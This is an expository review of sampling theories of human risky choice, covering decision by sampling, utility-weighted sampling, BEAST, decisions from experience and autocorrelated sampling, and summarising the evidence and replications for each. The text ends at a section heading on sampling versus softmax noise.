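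### Deriving the usual curves from everyday numbers

Economists and psychologists describe risky choices with curves that convert money into utility and probabilities into the weights people seem to give them. In the best-known example, prospect theory, which was introduced in 1979, Kahneman and Tversky chose the shapes of the curves to fit people's choices. Stewart, Chater and Brown tried to derive the shapes without choice data, by assuming that people's memories roughly mirror the world. If they do, the average value of an amount is the proportion of amounts in the world that are smaller. The value curve is then steepest where amounts are most common.

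For gains, Stewart and colleagues used about 320,000 payments into current accounts at a large British bank. Small payments were far more common than large ones, so an increase from £100 to £200 passes many more payments than an increase from £900 to £1,000. Plotting rank against payment size therefore gives a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. Economists call this shape concave and use it to explain why most people prefer a certain £1,000 to a 50% chance of £2,000. The curve was close to a power function with an exponent of 0.47. Earlier studies that estimated the exponent from people's judgments found values between 0.43 and 0.54.

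For losses, they used debits from the accounts. These were also mostly small, and there were more small debits than small credits. A small loss therefore ranks higher among losses than an equal gain does among gains, which makes the curve steeper for losses. This could explain loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, which leads most people to refuse an even chance of winning or losing £1,000.

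Probabilities require a different kind of data because people usually express them in words. When researchers asked people how likely it was to rain the next day, 340 answered with a phrase and 47 with a number. Stewart, Chater and Brown therefore counted phrases such as "a fair chance" in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, and assigned each phrase the probability it usually conveys. Phrases for very likely and very unlikely events were much more common than phrases for those in between. The curve derived from these counts is steep near 0 and 1 and flat in the middle, as in prospect theory.

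A curve of this shape can explain an inconsistency in people's choices. Kahneman and Tversky found that 80% of people preferred a certain £3,000 to an 80% chance of £4,000, yet 65% preferred a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, which shouldn't change the preference of anyone who maximizes expected utility. But if the curve is steep near 1, the difference between 80% and 100% feels large, while the difference between 20% and 25% feels small.

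The data for delays came from text on the internet, where short delays appear more often than long ones. Increasing a delay from one day to two therefore lowers an option's rank more than increasing it from ten days to eleven. This fits the finding that people may prefer 100 tomorrow to 110 the day after, but prefer 110 in eleven days to 100 in ten days.

One rule produces all these shapes from data that contain no choices, which is impressive, but nobody knows how closely a bank's records resemble what its customers remember. The match for gains also depends on the range of amounts. When Stewart included all the payments, the exponent dropped from 0.47 to 0.11, because the curve is flat above about £10,000. That would make a salary of £20,000 feel much the same as one of £80,000. Stewart's explanation is that people thinking about a salary or a house recall other large sums, not the price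 of a coffee. This is plausible, but it makes the theory's predictions depend on which amounts come to mind in each situation, which bank records can't show.

### Changing the amounts that people see

If value is rank, changing the amounts people have recently seen should change their choices. In *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, Noguchi and Stewart (2018) describe a field experiment in which customers leaving a supermarket chose between a 55% chance of £0.50 and a 15% chance of £1.50. The more prices on a customer's receipt fell between £0.50 and £1.50, the more likely the customer was to try for £1.50. The theory predicts this because each such price, though irrelevant to the lotteries, widens the gap in rank between the two prizes.

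Stewart and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory experiment in which two groups chose between a 40% chance of 75 points and a 30% chance of 100 points. The first group had just made choices involving widely spaced amounts, from 25 to 150 points, and closely spaced probabilities, from 30% to 40%. Among the values they had seen, 75 and 100 points were adjacent in rank, while 30% and 40% were the lowest and highest probabilities. This group preferred the 40% chance of 75 points. The second group, which had seen amounts from 75 to 100 points and probabilities from 10% to 60%, preferred the 30% chance of 100 points.

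Loss aversion seems to respond to the same kind of change. Many studies of it offer gains of up to £40 but losses of only up to £20, so £10 is a quarter of the way up the range of gains but halfway up the range of losses. Noguchi and Stewart report that loss aversion was weak or absent when gains and losses had the same range, and that people gave gains more weight than losses when losses had the wider range.

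Stewart and colleagues went further and tried to reshape the whole utility curve. In their first experiment, 41 students made 150 choices, such as between a 60% chance of £200 and a 100% chance of £10. The probabilities were the same for everyone, but half the students saw mostly small amounts (£10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500) and the rest saw the mirror image, with mostly large amounts (£10, £310, £410, £460, £490 and £500). Stewart and colleagues then worked out which utility curve best explained each group's choices.

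The curve was concave for students who saw mostly small amounts and convex (flat at first, then steeper) for those who saw mostly large amounts. The estimated utility of £200 in the first group was higher than that of £310 in the second. Two more experiments compared mostly small amounts with evenly spaced ones and gave similar results, although in one, with 124 people recruited online, the overall difference in curvature was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). Changing the probabilities or delays in similar experiments also shifted the estimated curves in the predicted direction. The effects were about as large as the differences between individuals.

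These results suggested that decades of earlier findings might reflect how the studies were designed. Researchers usually space their measurements more closely where they expect a curve to change fastest, such as among small amounts. If people judge by rank, this spacing would itself make the curve steeper there, so each study would confirm the expectations behind its design.

### A second look at the reshaped curves

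Researchers, including Stewart, have scrutinised the claim that experimenters can change the shape of a person's utility curve at will. *Reexamining How Utility and Weighting Functions Get Their Shapes* (Alempaki, Canic and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed five of the original experiments and added 14 new ones, for a total of 1,880 participants. Stewart and his six coauthors, all economists or psychologists, called the project a quasi-adversarial collaboration because they had different stakes in the theory but hadn't planned all the experiments together.

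The effect appeared in seven of eight close replications. In four experiments, the same people saw choices from both sets of amounts or probabilities, mixed together and unlabelled. These participants had only one set of recent values to compare with, so decision by sampling predicts a single curve for each of them. But when Alempaki and colleagues separated the choices by set and fitted a curve to each set, they again got two different curves.

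They measured the effect as the gap between the two curves at a chosen amount or probability, on a scale where the top of the curve is 1. The gap averaged 0.19 when separate groups saw the two sets (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.24) and 0.13 when the same people saw them mixed together (0.03 to 0.24). These estimates are too imprecise to rule out some contribution from comparisons with recent values, but they suggest that much of the original effect had another cause.

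Alempaki and colleagues also compared choices directly, without fitting curves. Some participants had seen mostly small amounts and others had seen evenly spaced amounts from £100 to £500, but 20 of the choices were identical for both groups. One of these was between an 80% chance of £100 and a 20% chance of £500. £100 was the third-best amount in the mostly small set but the worst in the evenly spaced set. People who had seen mostly small amounts should therefore have found £100 more attractive and chosen the safer option more often. Across the 20 choices, they chose it slightly less often (odds ratio 0.90, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 0.97).

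The difference between the curves probably comes from the assumption about noise used to fit them. The original analysis assumed that the chance of choosing a gamble depends only on the ratio of the two expected utilities, raised to a power that works like the inverse temperature in the softmax rule. Alempaki and colleagues simulated 200 agents who all had the same fixed, slightly concave utility curve and made random errors. When the errors were equally large in every choice, the analysis recovered the true curve fairly well from either set of amounts. When errors were larger in choices with a wider range of payoffs, it produced two different curves, much like those from the real experiments. A similar false difference appeared with agents who mostly maximized expected utility but tended to choose the safer option when stakes were high.

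The reshaped curves are therefore poor evidence for decision by sampling. This criticism applies less to the supermarket experiment and the one with 75 and 100 points, since both found differences in the choices themselves. However, Alempaki and colleagues didn't repeat those experiments, and their direct comparison of choices went against the theory. A related experiment, in which people thought about their birthdays before choosing between rewards at different delays, has also failed to replicate. It seems likely that recent experience sometimes affects how large an amount looks, but less likely that an amount's value depends only on its rank among recent values.

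### Choosing between options with several features

So far the theory gives a value to each amount or probability. To predict choices between gambles, Stewart and Simpson added a way to combine them. The person picks one feature of one option at random, perhaps a £3,000 prize, and compares it with another amount from the choice or from memory. If the feature wins, that option gets a point. She continues until one option is T points ahead. If a share d of the points goes to option A on average, she chooses A with probability

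P(A) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − d)/d)^T).

With d = 0.6, she chooses A 60% of the time if a lead of one point is enough and 77% if she waits for a lead of three. The model adds wins on money to wins on probability, whereas expected utility theory multiplies utility by probability. Even so, the model predicted the more popular option in all 16 of Kahneman and Tversky's choices it was tested on, with no parameters fitted to those choices.

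Noguchi and Stewart extended this process to three or more options. They drew on eye-tracking studies showing that people look back and forth between two options on one feature at a time, and more often between similar options. In their model, values close to others therefore enter more comparisons. A value also has to be noticeably better to win a comparison. It wins half the time with a 10% advantage and almost always with a 20% advantage.

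The extension was meant to explain some puzzling effects of adding a third option. Suppose car A uses less fuel, car B is cheaper, and people are equally likely to choose either. Adding a car that is slightly worse than A in both respects makes people more likely to choose A. The softmax rule can't produce this "attraction effect" if the values of A and B stay fixed, because a new option then lowers the probability of choosing each existing one. In Noguchi and Stewart's model, A gains because it can beat the new car on both price and fuel, while B can beat the new car only on price.

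If the new car instead uses even less fuel than A but costs much more, A becomes the compromise and people choose it more often. In the model, this happens because A lies between the other two cars and is close to both, so it is compared more often. Adding a near-copy of B takes more buyers from B than from A. The model often compares B with its copy, but the differences are too small for either to win often.

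Noguchi and Stewart tested these effects with everyday products such as mouthwash. They recruited 503 people online and excluded 150 who had chosen a clearly inferior product in at least one check question. The remaining 353 showed all three effects, but two rival models, in which people add up differences in size instead of counting wins, predicted the choices about equally well. Noguchi and Stewart argue that their model accounts for more of the other effects in the literature, though not the endowment effect, the tendency to value things more once we own them. They also count the reshaped utility curves among the model's successes, but Alempaki and colleagues have since put those curves in doubt.

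With the settings Noguchi and Stewart use to illustrate the three effects, a person makes only 2.5 comparisons on average before choosing, so someone choosing between the same cars again would often make different comparisons and pick a different car. The 2.5 figure follows from a stopping threshold they set, though, and isn't a count of the comparisons people make. The model also predicts that expertise will weaken all three effects, because someone who knows many cars can compare each one with remembered cars as well as with those on offer. Other studies have found that familiarity weakens the attraction and compromise effects.

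### Why a mind might record ranks

Judging by rank discards a lot of information because it ignores how much values differ. A $10 value beating $8 counts the same as it beating $9.99. Heng, Woodford and Polania (2020), in *Efficient sampling and noisy decisions*, argue that this can still be a good use of limited mental resources. Their argument belongs to efficient coding theory, which holds that the brain represents the world in a way that makes the most of its limited capacity.

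They imagine a mind that represents a quantity v with n simple units that each respond either "high" or "low". Each unit responds "high" with probability θ(v), so the number of "high" responses follows a binomial distribution, as does the number of comparisons won.

If every unit used the same fixed cutoff, they would all give the same response, and the mind could only tell large quantities from small ones. Some random variation among the units is useful because the number of "high" responses then rises gradually with the quantity, which allows finer distinctions.

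Heng and colleagues worked out which θ(v) leads to the fewest mistakes about which of two quantities is larger. When n is large, the best rule is

θ(v) = sin²(πF(v)/2),

where F(v) is the proportion of quantities in the environment that are smaller than v. Decision by sampling corresponds to the simpler rule θ(v) = F(v), in which each unit compares v with one randomly remembered quantity. Both rules make the finest distinctions where quantities are common. They agree about the middle of the distribution and differ towards the ends: for a quantity that beats only 10% of the others, the best rule gives a probability of about 2% and decision by sampling gives 10%.

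The mind has to know the whole distribution to follow the best rule. Decision by sampling needs only one remembered example per unit and adapts by itself when the environment changes. Heng and colleagues show that it is only slightly less accurate, so it could be the better choice when learning the distribution takes a lot of effort.

In one test of decision by sampling, seven people saw two clouds of dots for a fifth of a second and chose which had more. Each person did this about 2,400 times over four days. On two of the days they earned money for correct answers, and on the other two for the number of dots in the cloud they chose. The ideal rule differs between these schemes, but decision by sampling described the choices of six of the seven people best under the first scheme and all seven under the second. In a follow-up experiment, it described the choices of all six people best under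 both schemes. Another seven people saw a different mix of dot numbers, and their responses gradually shifted towards what the theory predicts for that mix.

These experiments test the theory's predictions about variability more directly than the work on utility curves, because each model predicts how often people will confuse different pairs of numbers. The best-fitting number of samples for decision by sampling was about 24 in the first experiment and 34 in the second, far more than the one or few samples people might use to imagine an evening out. However, the units could work in parallel, and people do not consciously recall 24 clouds of dots in a fifth of a second. It is still unclear whether people judge money or restaurants in the same way.

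Bhui and Gershman proposed a related account in 2018. Heng and colleagues describe it as also starting from a small number of remembered values, but allowing each comparison to produce any number between 0 and 1 instead of only a win or loss. A value that exceeds a remembered one by a wide margin can then score higher than one that barely exceeds it. With few samples, these graded comparisons convey more information than counting wins, but the mind must be able to register the size of a difference.

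### Is there a stable utility to infer?

Under decision by sampling, the diner might accept £50 for an hour's work on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday, just because the payments that came to mind on Monday were smaller.

According to the online overview *Decision by Sampling (DbS)*, the theory does without stable underlying values, and preferences emerge from the events people have observed and the comparisons they make. In this strong version of the theory, people have no underlying value that their judgments could get wrong. Stewart and colleagues are more cautious, saying that people may have no true utility function, or may have one that is easily swayed, and that only further evidence can decide between these possibilities. Alempaki and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent instability might disappear if researchers fitted the right model of choice, though they doubt that the right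 model will be easy to find.

Even under the strong version, the diner always prefers more money to less and a shorter wait to a longer one, since otherwise the comparisons would have no winner. But how much of one thing she will give up for another varies, because it depends on how each ranks among the examples she has in mind. If the pay and working hours she encounters stay much the same for years, her average trade-offs will be stable too, and an observer could mistake them for fixed preferences until she moved to a richer city and they changed.

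Averaging over many of her choices would reduce the noise from the payments she happened to recall each time, but it wouldn't remove the influence of all the payments she has come across. If value is only rank, an observer who measured her average valuation of £50 perfectly would learn where £50 ranks among those payments. To predict how she would value £50 somewhere else, the observer would also need to know what those payments were.

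## Which possibilities come to mind, and in what order

Decision by sampling explains why £50 looks generous to someone who has just recalled smaller payments, but not why she recalled those payments. The simplest assumption is that possibilities come to mind as often as they really occur and that each sample is independent of the last. Vul and colleagues assumed this when they worked out how many samples to take. The diner, who gives a good night a 60% chance, would then picture one 60% of the time, whatever she had pictured a moment earlier.

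Many theorists reject at least part of this assumption. Spicer, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies*, describe theories in which people sample rare or extreme outcomes too often, and others in which one thought affects the next. These two departures have different consequences for inferring preferences. If some outcomes come to mind too often, they bias a person's choices in one direction, and an observer can't remove that bias by averaging over many choices. If successive samples resemble each other, drawing more of them reduces the variability of her choices less than it would if the samples were independent.

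### Drawing extreme outcomes more often

Someone who imagines ten rounds of Russian roulette has a 16% chance of never imagining the gun firing. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, calculate that it would take 51 samples to reduce that chance below one in 10,000. Rarer disasters are much harder to notice. If riding a motorcycle without a helmet carries a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a rider would need almost 700,000 samples to have an even chance of considering that outcome.

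Lieder and colleagues propose that people get around this with something like importance sampling, a method from statistics. Instead of drawing outcomes according to their true probabilities p, the person draws them from another distribution q and corrects for the difference by giving each one a weight w = p/q. An outcome that comes up ten times too often gets a tenth of the weight. Let Δu(o) be how much she gains or loses by acting if outcome o occurs. Her estimate of the expected gain from k samples is

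estimate = Σ w(o) Δu(o) / Σ w(o), summing over the k samples.

With enough samples, any q that covers every outcome gives the right answer. With few samples, some choices of q lead to much larger errors than others. The average squared error is the squared bias (how far the estimates are off on average) plus the variance (how widely they scatter). As k grows, the squared bias shrinks in proportion to 1/k² and the variance only in proportion to 1/k. Lieder and colleagues therefore accept some bias and look for the q with the lowest variance, which is approximately

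(1/k) Σ p(o)² (Δu(o) − E)² / q(o), summing over all possible outcomes,

where E is the true expected gain. The values of q must add up to one, so making one outcome more common makes others less so. At the minimum, shifting a little probability between two outcomes makes no difference, which requires p(o)|Δu(o) − E| / q(o) to be the same for every outcome. The best distribution is therefore

q(o) ∝ p(o) |Δu(o) − E|.

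An outcome should come to mind more often the more probable it is and the further its value lies from the average. The person can't apply this rule exactly because the average is what she is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues suggest that she instead uses the average gain from similar past decisions, or zero if there are none. They call this utility-weighted sampling. If surviving a round of Russian roulette is worth 1 and dying is worth minus one billion, death is the first outcome to come to mind more than 99.99% of the time, so one sample is enough for her to refuse.

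For a choice between two options, Δu is the difference between their utilities, and E is set to zero. Each sample then has a weight proportional to 1/|Δu|, so it contributes either +1 or −1. The person only has to count how many of the imagined situations favour each option. The stakes in a situation affect how often she imagines it, but not how much it counts.

The diner, for example, gains 3 points by going to the new restaurant on a good night and loses 2 on a bad one. Multiplying these amounts by their probabilities gives 1.8 and 0.8, so she pictures a good night 69% of the time instead of 60%. If she decides on one sample, she picks the better restaurant more often and chooses differently on 43% of pairs of Fridays, down from 48%. The effect is larger in an example from Lieder and colleagues, where someone can take $1 for sure or a ticket that wins $99 one time in ten and otherwise loses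 $1. The ticket is worth $9 on average, but a person who draws one sample at the true probabilities chooses it only 10% of the time. With utility-weighted sampling, the person imagines winning, and so chooses the ticket, 84% of the time.

Her estimates are biased, however. With a single sample the weights cancel out, so someone who pictures death in Russian roulette puts the expected loss at one billion, six times the true figure. She still makes the right choice. But the argument for ignoring bias relies on bias shrinking faster than variance as the number of samples grows, so it is weakest for people who take very few samples, and those are the people the theory is meant to describe.

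### How well the theory fits

If extreme events come to mind too often, people should overestimate how common they are. Lieder and colleagues asked people online how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. The 78 people who passed the attention checks overestimated the frequency of suicide by more than 900% and of divorce by 27%, but underestimated the frequency of moving home by 52%. Across events, overestimation rose with extremity (rank correlation 0.46). But the extreme events were also rarer, and people tend to overestimate rare events anyway.

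Madan, Ludvig and Spetch tested whether extreme outcomes come to mind first even when they aren't rare. People in their experiments chose repeatedly between two doors and learned the payoffs from experience. One door always gave 20 points, while the other gave 40 or nothing with equal probability. Another pair of doors took away points in the same amounts. When asked about a risky door, most people thought first of the gain or loss of 40, although 0 came up just as often. They also chose the risky door more often for gains (45%) than for losses (35%). When gambles are described instead, people usually take more risks to avoid losses. Prospect theory's probability curve can't explain this result, because it gives every 50% chance the same weight.

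Utility-weighted sampling also does fairly well on described gambles. Lieder and colleagues tested it on 60 problems from a prediction competition, where its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the proportion of people who chose the riskier option. The best models reached 0.92. However, its predictions were too close to 50%. On problems where most people chose the riskier option, they did so 79% of the time on average, compared with 66% in the model.

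The theory can also explain why people sometimes put a higher price on one gamble but choose the other. People pricing a gamble consider it alone, so its largest payoffs come to mind, but when choosing they think of situations where the two gambles differ most. In simulations with a 40% chance of $2 and an 80% chance of $1, 42% of simulated people favoured one gamble when pricing and the other when choosing. Real people do this almost half the time. The theory fails to explain some other patterns, including certain choices in which people change their minds when both probabilities are divided by the same number. Lieder and colleagues think that in these cases people distort probabilities regardless of the outcomes.

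Some of the theory's correct predictions depend on a second source of noise. For example, suppose a person can choose between a 5% chance of $100 and $5 for sure. The gamble is $95 better if it wins and $5 worse if it loses. Multiplying each difference by its probability gives $4.75 in both cases, so winning and losing come to mind equally often, and sampling alone would make the person indifferent. The model predicts that people will tend to gamble, as they do, only because it also adds random error to the value of each outcome. This error is more likely to reverse a $5 disadvantage than a $95 advantage.

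The best-fitting number of samples varies a lot, from ten for the described gambles to one or two for some experiments with doors. In one of the one-sample fits, the model also assumed that people chose completely at random 64% of the time. These fits are good evidence that extreme outcomes get extra weight, but they provide little evidence about how many samples people take or how much of the variability in their choices comes from sampling.

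### Adding simulations to a best estimate

BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools, is a model that Erev and colleagues developed to predict choices between gambles. It assumes that people have a good idea of each gamble's average payoff but are also swayed by a few imagined outcomes. A person chooses A over B if

(EV(A) − EV(B)) + (S(A) − S(B)) + e > 0,

where EV is the expected payoff, S is the average of the k outcomes she imagines for that option, and e is a random error. The value of k differs between people, and the best fit had it range from one to three.

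For each simulation, the person uses one of four methods. She may draw an outcome at its true probability, treat all outcomes as equally likely, focus on the worst outcome of each option, or consider only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss. Take a choice between £2 for sure and a gamble that pays £101 with probability 1% and £1 otherwise. Both are worth £2 on average, so the best estimates are equal. A simulation at the true probabilities favours the sure £2 99% of the time, but one that treats the outcomes as equally likely favours the gamble half the time. Erev and colleagues found that 52% of people chose the gamble.

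BEAST also explains why people rarely choose a dominated gamble. When a person draws outcomes at their true probabilities, she imagines the same luck for both options. If she pictures herself in the luckiest 12% for one gamble, she does so for the other as well, and the dominated gamble can never come out ahead. The model also sets e, the noise added after the options have been evaluated, to zero in these cases, so it predicts no errors. In other choices, BEAST combines sampling noise with e, which can be large compared with a payoff of a few pounds. Erev and colleagues chose the model's settings to reproduce 14 known patterns of choice, so reproducing them is not an independent test.

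### When people learn the odds from experience

People often give rare outcomes too much weight when they read a description of a gamble, but too little when they learn the odds by trying it. *Decisions from experience* (Hertwig and Pleskac, 2010) discusses experiments in which people clicked on two boxes on a screen to see payoffs. They could click as often as they liked before choosing one box to play for real money. They typically stopped after about seven clicks on each box, and in 50.3% of trials in one study, they never saw the rare outcome.

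After only a few draws, a person is more likely to underestimate a rare outcome than to overestimate it, even though the average estimate across people is correct. If an outcome has a 10% chance, someone who draws ten times will see it once on average, but she has a 35% chance of never seeing it and only a 26% chance of seeing it more than once. The average is still correct because the overestimates are larger than the underestimates. A count of choices gives each person equal weight, however large the error, so the larger overestimates don't make up for the more common underestimates.

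Small samples also make options look more different than they are. In one problem, a box that paid $32 with probability 10% was worth only 20 cents more on average than a box that always paid $3. Someone who drew seven times from the risky box and never won would see an average difference of $3 in favour of the other box. Hertwig and Pleskac suggest that people stop early partly because such differences make the choice look easy. In their simulations of 1,000 pairs of gambles, picking the option with the higher sample average led to the better gamble about 60% of the time with one draw from each and 81% with seven. The apparent difference was largest with very small samples, but people don't stop that early, so they seem to care about reliability too.

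BEAST accounts for the contrast between description and experience by assuming that people rely more on unbiased simulations once they have seen some results. With only one to three simulations, a rare outcome usually won't come up. Lieder and colleagues instead combine utility-weighted sampling with learning and forgetting, so a rare outcome may be missing from memory or have faded from it. Their models correctly predicted which way people's choices would shift between description and experience in 95% of the competition problems. Experience can therefore make people neglect an outcome because it is rare, or give it too much weight because it is extreme and they have seen it.

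### Samples that lead to one another

In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) reject the assumption that samples are independent. People would need to know the probability of every hypothesis to draw independently from the posterior, and sampling was meant to make that unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people move from one hypothesis to a nearby one, so each sample resembles the last.

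Suppose 24 dots flash on a screen and a woman has to say whether there were more than 25. Her hypotheses are the possible numbers of dots. In a simple version of the process, she starts with a number, such as 27, and considers one close to it, such as 26. If 26 is more probable given what she saw, she moves to it. If 26 is half as probable, she moves to it half the time and otherwise stays at 27. She compares only two hypotheses at a time. Over many steps, she visits each number in proportion to its posterior probability, but at first she stays close to where she started. Zhu and colleagues use a more elaborate version, though most of their results only require samples that are local and positively correlated.

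This kind of dependence makes extra samples less useful. Suppose that half the time the diner's next imagined evening is the same as the last, and otherwise she draws a new one according to the true probabilities. After picturing three evenings, she would choose the worse restaurant 39% of the time, compared with 35% if the three samples were independent and 40% if she pictured only one.

In the dot task, each sample counts as a vote for "more than 25" or against it. The woman stops when one answer is ahead by a set number of votes, such as two, and gives that answer. Her response time depends on how many samples she needed. Her confidence is the share of votes for her answer, after adding one imaginary vote to each side:

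confidence = (votes for the chosen answer + 1) / (all votes + 2).

If a person's first two samples agree, her confidence is 3/4, or 75%. If she decides after 100 samples that split 51 to 49, it is 52/102, or about 51%. This matches the finding that people are more confident in decisions they make quickly. Yet people become both slower and more confident when experimenters ask them to be accurate. The model explains this too, because someone who wants to be accurate keeps sampling until one option has a larger lead.

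Positively correlated samples help explain why wrong answers tend to take longer than right ones when a task is hard and accuracy matters. If samples were independent and both answers needed the same lead, right and wrong answers would take equally long on average. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, errors were slower only when the samples were correlated and the number of samples was flexible. When a task is easy and people are in a hurry, errors are usually faster. Their model reproduces this by giving a one-vote head start to whichever answer was right on the previous trial, which sometimes leads to a quick mistake.

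Where the person starts searching can also affect her judgment. People judge a category more probable when its description includes a typical example, and less probable when it includes an atypical one, even though the category is the same. A typical example starts the search among probable cases. The starting point would make no difference if samples were independent.

Zhu and colleagues wanted to reproduce many patterns with one process, so they didn't try to fit the exact numbers in any one task. Some support for this process comes from other studies by the University of Warwick's SAMPLING project, in which people's successive estimates usually changed a little and occasionally a lot, and stayed correlated over many trials. If a person's thinking on one trial starts near where it ended on the last, her errors will also carry over between trials, whereas the softmax rule assumes that errors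 are independent.

### Keeping a hypothesis until the evidence goes against it

People may also keep a sample while it still works instead of drawing a new one. In *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*, Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014) studied a rule for learners who hold one hypothesis at a time. When new evidence arrives, the learner keeps her hypothesis with a probability equal to the probability of that evidence under the hypothesis. Otherwise she draws one from the updated posterior, which may be the same hypothesis.

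In one of their experiments, red blocks switched on a toy five times out of six, green blocks three times and blue blocks once. The learner then had to guess the colour of a block that had lost its cover. Suppose she guesses red, and the toy stays off when the block is placed on it. A red block would do this one time in six, so she keeps her guess with probability 1/6. Otherwise she draws a new guess from the posterior, which gives red a probability of 11% if the colours were equally likely to begin with. Since she can draw red again, her total probability of saying red is 26%.

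A group of such learners still gives each answer as often as the posterior says it should. If d is the evidence, the proportion of the group that holds hypothesis h afterwards is

P(h) P(d | h) + (1 − P(d)) P(h | d).

The term before the plus sign is the proportion of learners who already held h and kept it. The term after it is the proportion who gave up their hypothesis and drew h. By Bayes' rule, P(h) P(d | h) equals P(d) P(h | d), so the total is P(h | d), the posterior probability of h. The group's answers are therefore distributed as if everyone had drawn a new sample, but each learner changes her mind less often.

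Bonawitz and colleagues first tested this with blocks that lit up when they touched. People guessed how the blocks worked, saw one demonstration that ruled out 12 of 16 possibilities, and guessed again. Among those whose first guess fitted the demonstration, only 2 of 15 young children and 3 of 20 adults changed it. If they had drawn new samples, 42% of the children and 62% of the adults should have changed theirs.

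In the task with the toy, people guessed the block's colour before and after each of four demonstrations. Win-stay, lose-sample fitted the adults' guesses better than independent sampling, but the children switched more often, and independent sampling fitted their guesses better. Bonawitz and colleagues suspected that the children took repeated questions from the same adult as a hint that their guesses were wrong. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a new adult asking each time, win-stay, lose-sample fitted the children's guesses better too.

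These results are evidence against people drawing a new sample every time, but people may stick to an answer for other reasons. If each child started with a settled favourite among the 16 possibilities, she would also keep it after a demonstration that fitted it. The group's answers would still vary, but because different children had different favourites, not because each child was sampling.

### Asking people what they imagine

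Choices give only indirect evidence about what comes to mind, because different samples can lead to the same choice. Spicer, Li and colleagues therefore asked people to write down possible outcomes before choosing. They recruited 52 people for one experiment and 51 for another, and showed each person eight pairs of gambles. In one pair, the options were £2 for sure, or a 1% chance of £101 and a 99% chance of £1.

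Participants pictured each gamble as a jar of balls marked with sums of money. For two minutes they typed the results of imaginary draws, alternating between the two jars, and then chose the gamble they preferred. They knew that one of their chosen gambles would be played for a bonus. In the second experiment they also made all eight choices before typing any outcomes. Spicer and colleagues excluded one person from the first experiment and five from the second for mostly typing only the best outcomes. The remaining participants typed about 27 outcomes per gamble in the first experiment and 24 in the second.

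People typed likely outcomes more often than unlikely ones, but the difference was smaller than the difference in probability. An outcome's share of the responses rose by only 0.80 percentage points for each extra percentage point of probability in the first experiment, and by 0.70 in the second. The fitted line for the first experiment puts an outcome with a 10% chance at about 14% of responses, and one with an 80% chance at about 70%. This is roughly what would happen if people usually followed the probabilities but sometimes picked any of the listed outcomes regardless of probability, as they can in BEAST.

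The first outcome people typed for each gamble showed no such bias. Its frequency rose by 1.10 percentage points for each percentage point of probability in the first experiment and by 0.93 in the second, and neither figure differed significantly from 1. These estimates are less precise because they are based on average rates for only 23 outcomes. The 95% confidence interval in the second experiment ran from 0.72 to 1.13, so the difference between first and later responses is less certain there.

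The size of a payoff made no detectable difference once probability was taken into account, which is a problem for utility-weighted sampling. In the gamble with a 1% chance of £101, that theory predicts that £101 will come to mind about half the time. The fitted lines give about 8% and 11%. Spicer and colleagues note that their payoffs may not have been extreme enough to show the effect. In other settings, value does seem to affect what people think of. According to *The Development of the "First Thing That Comes to Mind"*, adults combine how common something is with how good it is. But that is a pull towards good examples, whereas Lieder and colleagues predict a pull towards both very good and very bad outcomes.

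People also typed the same outcome for a gamble twice in a row less often than if their responses had been independent, by about six percentage points. They repeated an outcome 57% of the time in the first experiment and 54% in the second. When they switched in a gamble with more than two outcomes, they tended to move to a similar amount. Small moves fit a local search, but avoiding repetition doesn't fit the simple chain described above, which often stays where it is. Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation*, found signs of momentum, a tendency to keep moving in the same direction, when people tried to produce random sequences. A search with momentum would produce both small steps and fewer repetitions.

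Avoiding repetition would make choices vary less, whereas the diner's repeated evenings make them vary more. A person who moves on after each outcome covers the possibilities more evenly, so the average of her samples varies less from one occasion to the next.

### Does this reveal what people imagine silently?

The outcomes people typed modestly improved predictions of their choices. Spicer and colleagues compared 12 ways of turning these outcomes into a preference. The best method averaged the square roots of the amounts, which makes large sums count for less. A model that used only the gambles' descriptions predicted 66.9% of choices correctly in the first experiment and 77.5% in the second. Adding the typed outcomes raised these figures to 72.1% and 80.4%.

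The typing task may have changed the thinking it was meant to record, so it doesn't show that people would have imagined the same outcomes without being asked. In the second experiment, people chose the riskier gamble in about 44% of cases before typing and 51% afterwards. Typing rare outcomes too often may have made the large prizes more attractive. Spicer and colleagues found no such increase when they reanalysed data from Erev and colleagues, whose participants repeated the same choices without typing anything, but that study used different participants and a different procedure.

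People may also have avoided repetition because the instructions led them to try to look random. *Random Generation is What Comes to Mind* notes that most theories of how people make up random sequences assume that they monitor what they have said and adjust what they say next. Spicer and colleagues cite a recent comparison that found similar patterns whether people tried to be random or just reported what came to mind, which makes this explanation less likely.

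People also spent two minutes typing outcomes for each pair, whereas in Erev and colleagues' study they took about ten seconds to choose. In *People Need About Five Seconds to be Random*, Castillo, Leon Villagra and colleagues (2024) asked people for random examples of heights and life spans, and found that they needed four to five seconds for each random example, however fast they had to respond. At that rate, someone who chooses in ten seconds has time for only about two independent samples. Vul and colleagues had in mind a few hundred milliseconds per sample, which is far faster, although people may well be faster when they don't have to report anything.

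The unbiased first responses may be the best guide to silent thought if people normally decide on their first few samples, but that is hard to reconcile with what people chose before they typed anything. At that point, 52% preferred the 1% chance of £101 to the sure £2. Someone who averages a few samples drawn at the true probabilities will prefer this gamble only if £101 comes up at least once. With ten samples that happens 10% of the time, and it takes 69 samples to reach 50%. People must therefore have thought of £101 more often than their first responses suggest, or been influenced by something other than samples. One such influence, included in BEAST, is the average value of each option. Someone who noticed that both were worth £2 on average could have chosen either.

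## How sampling noise differs from softmax noise

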